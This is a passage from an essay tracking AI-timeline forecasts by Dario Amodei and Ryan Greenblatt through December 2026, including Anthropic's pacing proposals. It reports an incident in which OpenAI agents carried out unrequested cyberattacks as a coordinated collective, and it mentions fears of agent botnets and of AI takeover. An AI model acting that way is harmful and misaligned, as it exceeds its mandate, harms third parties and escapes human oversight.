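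Greenblatt did not want to wait that long, and Anthropic had named few earlier signs to look for, so he built his own timeline. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own development, and compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. The milestones are his guess at what Anthropic ought to expect, and the company never adopted them.

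| Date | What should have happened inside a leading AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
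| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

The March milestone was nearly met. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. He had forecast 1.75 times by the end of December, so he had been too cautious.

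For June, the answer depends on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from April, Greenblatt described two big software projects in which AI agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work after an hour or two of instructions and some reminders. Such projects suit AI because a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. Claude had also written a C compiler almost entirely by itself, a kind of project Greenblatt's timeline had placed in October or November. But when he set his agents to improve something in AI research that experts had already optimised, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. The June milestone was about ordinary work inside an AI company, much less of which is easy to check.

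The September milestone is hard to judge from outside, because it concerns tasks picked at random within a company. By the start of December, AI had not met that month's milestone. It did a growing share of the leading labs' research, but people still did some of the engineering. The pace early in the year had already made a miss likely. Greenblatt's timeline needed events to move about 1.6 times as fast as in *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* found them moving about 0.65 times as fast. At that rate, AI would fully automate coding in 2028.

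Greenblatt's main reason for doubt has weakened. He relied on measurements by METR, a research group that tracks AI models' time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, so he expected it to reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, growth had sped up from about threefold to about tenfold a year. Amodei cited a horizon of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. A year of growth would take that to about 13 hours at the old rate and about 40 at the new one. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of the labs' compute.

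Greenblatt also argued that even a steep trend on test tasks would make full automation look closer than it was. Test tasks are tidier than real ones, beating a decent engineer is easier than beating the best, and the last few skills might take a long time to train. This objection held up better, at least until the spring of 2026, because AI got much further with easily checked software than with messier work. In April he named poor judgement as the biggest obstacle in his own attempts to automate safety research. In his trial on AI research, the agents were not very good at finding ideas or choosing between them, and seemed to spend most of their time on small adjustments.

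His last reason can't be tested until engineering is fully automated. He thought powerful AI might take another one to four years after that, because progress also depends on ideas and compute. He estimated that even if engineers worked ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70%.

In April 2026, Greenblatt almost doubled the probability he gave to full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Anthropic later published two scenarios for 2028, a year by which it expected "transformative AI systems to have arrived". That expectation is compatible with its forecast of early 2027 but allows for a delay of more than a year.

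## 2026: one to three years, then a call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei largely stopped naming calendar years and began giving the number of years until powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he repeated his 2024 definition and wrote that such AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be "considerably further out". He presented this as something he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, but in 2024 he had given 2026 as the earliest year, while one to two years from January 2026 means January 2027 to January 2028.

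He was more specific about the odds than in 2024, giving a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" in the next few. He mostly extrapolated from past progress. Three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now it was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. If the trend continued, he wrote, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He said it might not continue but pointed out that it had held for a decade.

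He thought progress might be even faster than this, because AI was starting to help build its successors. Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code, so the company built the next Claude faster, and that model could then do more of the work. He thought that within one to two years, one generation of models might build the next by itself.

In February Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by perhaps 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months before. At 20%, a year's progress takes ten months. He expected the gain to keep growing, but smoothly, and cited Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit the gain for the whole. If programming took half the time needed to build a model and AI did it instantly, building the model would go only twice as fast. Patel objected that the lab with the best coding model ought to be pulling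 ahead by now, yet the leading labs kept swapping places. Amodei replied that the effect had only just become large enough to matter, and that Anthropic could not fully prevent its competitors from using its models.

The press again dropped some of Amodei's hedges. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that, according to Amodei, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Kahn thought this might be his most explicit prediction yet. But Amodei had written that he was not assuming powerful AI would definitely arrive in that time. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had quoted him more fully the day before, including his remark that continued progress "is not certain".

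### Ninety percent in ten years

Amodei gave Patel his clearest probabilities so far. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. The other half reflected the possibility that AI would still struggle with tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good results from bad ones. Amodei already saw skills carry over from checkable tasks to the others, but he was not certain they would carry over completely. For programming, where a computer can test the result, he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years.

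He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country of geniuses would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three, which would be by February 2029. His figures are too inconsistent to show whether he had become more or less confident, and he was probably using them loosely. The 50/50 is lower than the 70% or 80% he gave in March 2025 for almost the same dates, and his 90% for 2036 is hard to reconcile with his February 2025 statement that powerful AI would almost certainly come by 2030. But later in the 2026 interview he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%" and said he had very high conviction that it would happen within a few years.

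Amodei also recalled his earlier forecast loosely. He told Patel that in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had said powerful AI would come in 2026, maybe 2027, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. In the essay, 2026 was only the earliest possibility.

Amodei said his theory had not changed since his 2017 document, the "Big Blob of Compute", but he now had evidence that it also applied to RL. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, a model's score rises by about the same amount each time a lab multiplies the amount of RL training by a fixed factor. He compared RL now to language models around the time of GPT-2, when broader data made them generalise. Labs had started RL with mathematics contests, moved on to code and were now adding many other kinds of task.

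Patel wondered why models needed so much training if they were close to human ability, since a person can learn Excel without specially built practice environments. Amodei agreed it was a real puzzle that models train on trillions of words and people don't, but he guessed that it didn't matter. A network starts out as random numbers, whereas evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so training has to do some of what evolution did for people. Once trained, a model can take in about a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and learn from them on the spot.

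Patel granted that Amodei had been right in 2023 about models that could pass for an educated person in conversation, but Patel had expected such a model to automate much of white-collar work too. He still hired people for simple text jobs because, unlike models, people get better over months. When he asked when AI could match a video editor with six months' experience on his show, Amodei gave the same one to three years. Amodei thought existing methods might be enough, though he wasn't sure, and saw a good chance that labs would work out how to make models retain what they learn on the job within a year or two.

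### Why arrival and effects have different dates

Amodei described two fast exponentials, one in what models can do and a later one in their diffusion through the economy. Claude Code is easy to install, but large companies adopt it months after start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff must approve it and managers must plan how thousands of developers will use it. Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it can read a company's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has proved itself. Amodei answered that AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast.

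The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Amodei's economic forecasts harder to test, because slow diffusion can explain almost any shortfall. He did not use it to claim that AGI was already here. He said that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it".

Patel also asked why Anthropic was buying compute more cautiously than its competitors if Amodei believed his own dates. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company had to decide early in 2026 how much compute it would need in 2027. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic had ordered compute to match, it would have committed to spending about $1 trillion a year for five years, and Amodei said that revenue of even $800 billion would then bankrupt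 it. If growth slowed to fivefold a year, revenue would be only $250 billion, and the company could go bankrupt even if its revenue was on course to reach $1 trillion just one year late.

Amodei thought the big revenues might follow one or two years after powerful AI, or conceivably five, so his caution about compute is weak evidence of when he expected the technology itself. That caution also left Anthropic short of compute. By May, according to a Fortune headline, the company was renting Elon Musk's data centre to cope with its growth.

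His best-known economic forecast is also about effects. In 2025 he warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Amodei repeated the range in January 2026 and explained that it was longer than his range for powerful AI because some companies would take years to adopt the technology. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. While a machine does 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and employment may even grow. He expected the losses to come when AI could do nearly everything, including the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. So if offices are still full in 2027, that alone won't show that powerful AI is late. (He did not say whether the five years ran from 2025 or 2026.)

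### The case for slowing down

In January Amodei still thought that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible: export controls on chips could delay China by a few years, and democracies could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

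By June he wanted binding regulation, with compulsory tests for the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer", which meant until between June 2027 and June 2028. "Likely" is stronger than January's "decent chance", though it was conditional on the scaling laws holding. He still put powerful AI one to two years away, although five months had passed.

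Anthropic had already made some temporary changes of pace when Amodei called for a general slowdown. In early September, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for more coordination on pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by a recent incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

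Amodei worried that in six to 12 months (March to September 2027), a similar group with greater abilities could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reported that Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, also expected AI's abilities to become "quite scary" within a year.

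The claim of faster progress has some outside support. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a graph by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows the loss of newly trained models improving much faster over the past year or so. This fits Amodei's account, although the speed-up began before the summer and the graph can't show how much of it was due to AI's own work.

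Amodei thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehaved in interesting ways, so researchers could learn a lot from them. He believed that if slowing down gained even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and researchers used it well, they could greatly reduce the danger.

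This is close to what he told Wiblin in 2017, when he suspected that some safety problems would be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before AGI. If so, extra time is most useful shortly before AGI, and his call to slow down follows from his belief that AGI is near. This reasoning is a weaker answer to his own objection from January that others would carry on. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states, but Anthropic could commit itself only to the first of these.

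Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, thought Amodei's concern was genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already did much of the testing it wanted governments to impose on others. He also doubted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, since they would either earn salaries as large as Anthropic's, paid by people invested in the company, or end up applying for jobs there.

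Amodei had addressed such charges in the essay, writing that Anthropic had studied the risks and argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put caution before speed. In November he added that it had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. But these statements mostly defend his sincerity, which Karpf had already granted. Amodei had also written that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which is rather close to Karpf's point. This doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence of faster progress from outside Anthropic.

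### A six-week delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) less than two weeks after Anthropic went public in November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that everything was now happening faster and that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and he thought AI could not yet build its successors without any human involvement but might soon be able to.

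He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

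Anthropic put off one training run but carried on with its research. The delay may hurt the company, but it gives the world little extra time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported that, in the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thought slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

Amodei's other measure would do more. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and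 found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

On these estimates, none of the steps would gain close to the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, thought that gaining one year would take a 15% cap on the compute companies use to make models more capable, starting in January 2027. All these figures come from one group or its model and are very uncertain. Lifland also thought that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years. If he is right, even the delay Amodei hoped for would be too short.

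### Powerful AI and the AI of December 2026

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, did not exist at the start of December 2026, but AI had met parts of his definition. The clearest example is proving unsolved theorems. In January, he had seen models only beginning to make progress on this.

The definition also covers biology, engineering and writing extremely good novels. But AI's biggest successes were in mathematics, theoretical computer science and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. This is what one would expect if Amodei's remaining doubt about RL is justified.

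AI had partly met the requirement for long independent work. Models often finished day-long software tasks, but the definition also covers every kind of remote work and tasks that last weeks. In February Amodei had told Patel that models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer. Their score on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

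AI agents could certainly cooperate. Amodei wrote that those in the OpenAI incident had essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". It is harder to tell from outside whether any company could run millions of copies of its best model at ten times human speed, and the year's best-known results are little evidence of how well AI could direct a laboratory.

Other forecasters had moved closer to Amodei's timelines. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz added that many sceptics remained.

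In January, Kahn judged that Amodei had been largely accurate about when certain AI abilities would arrive, but less reliable about their effects on the world.
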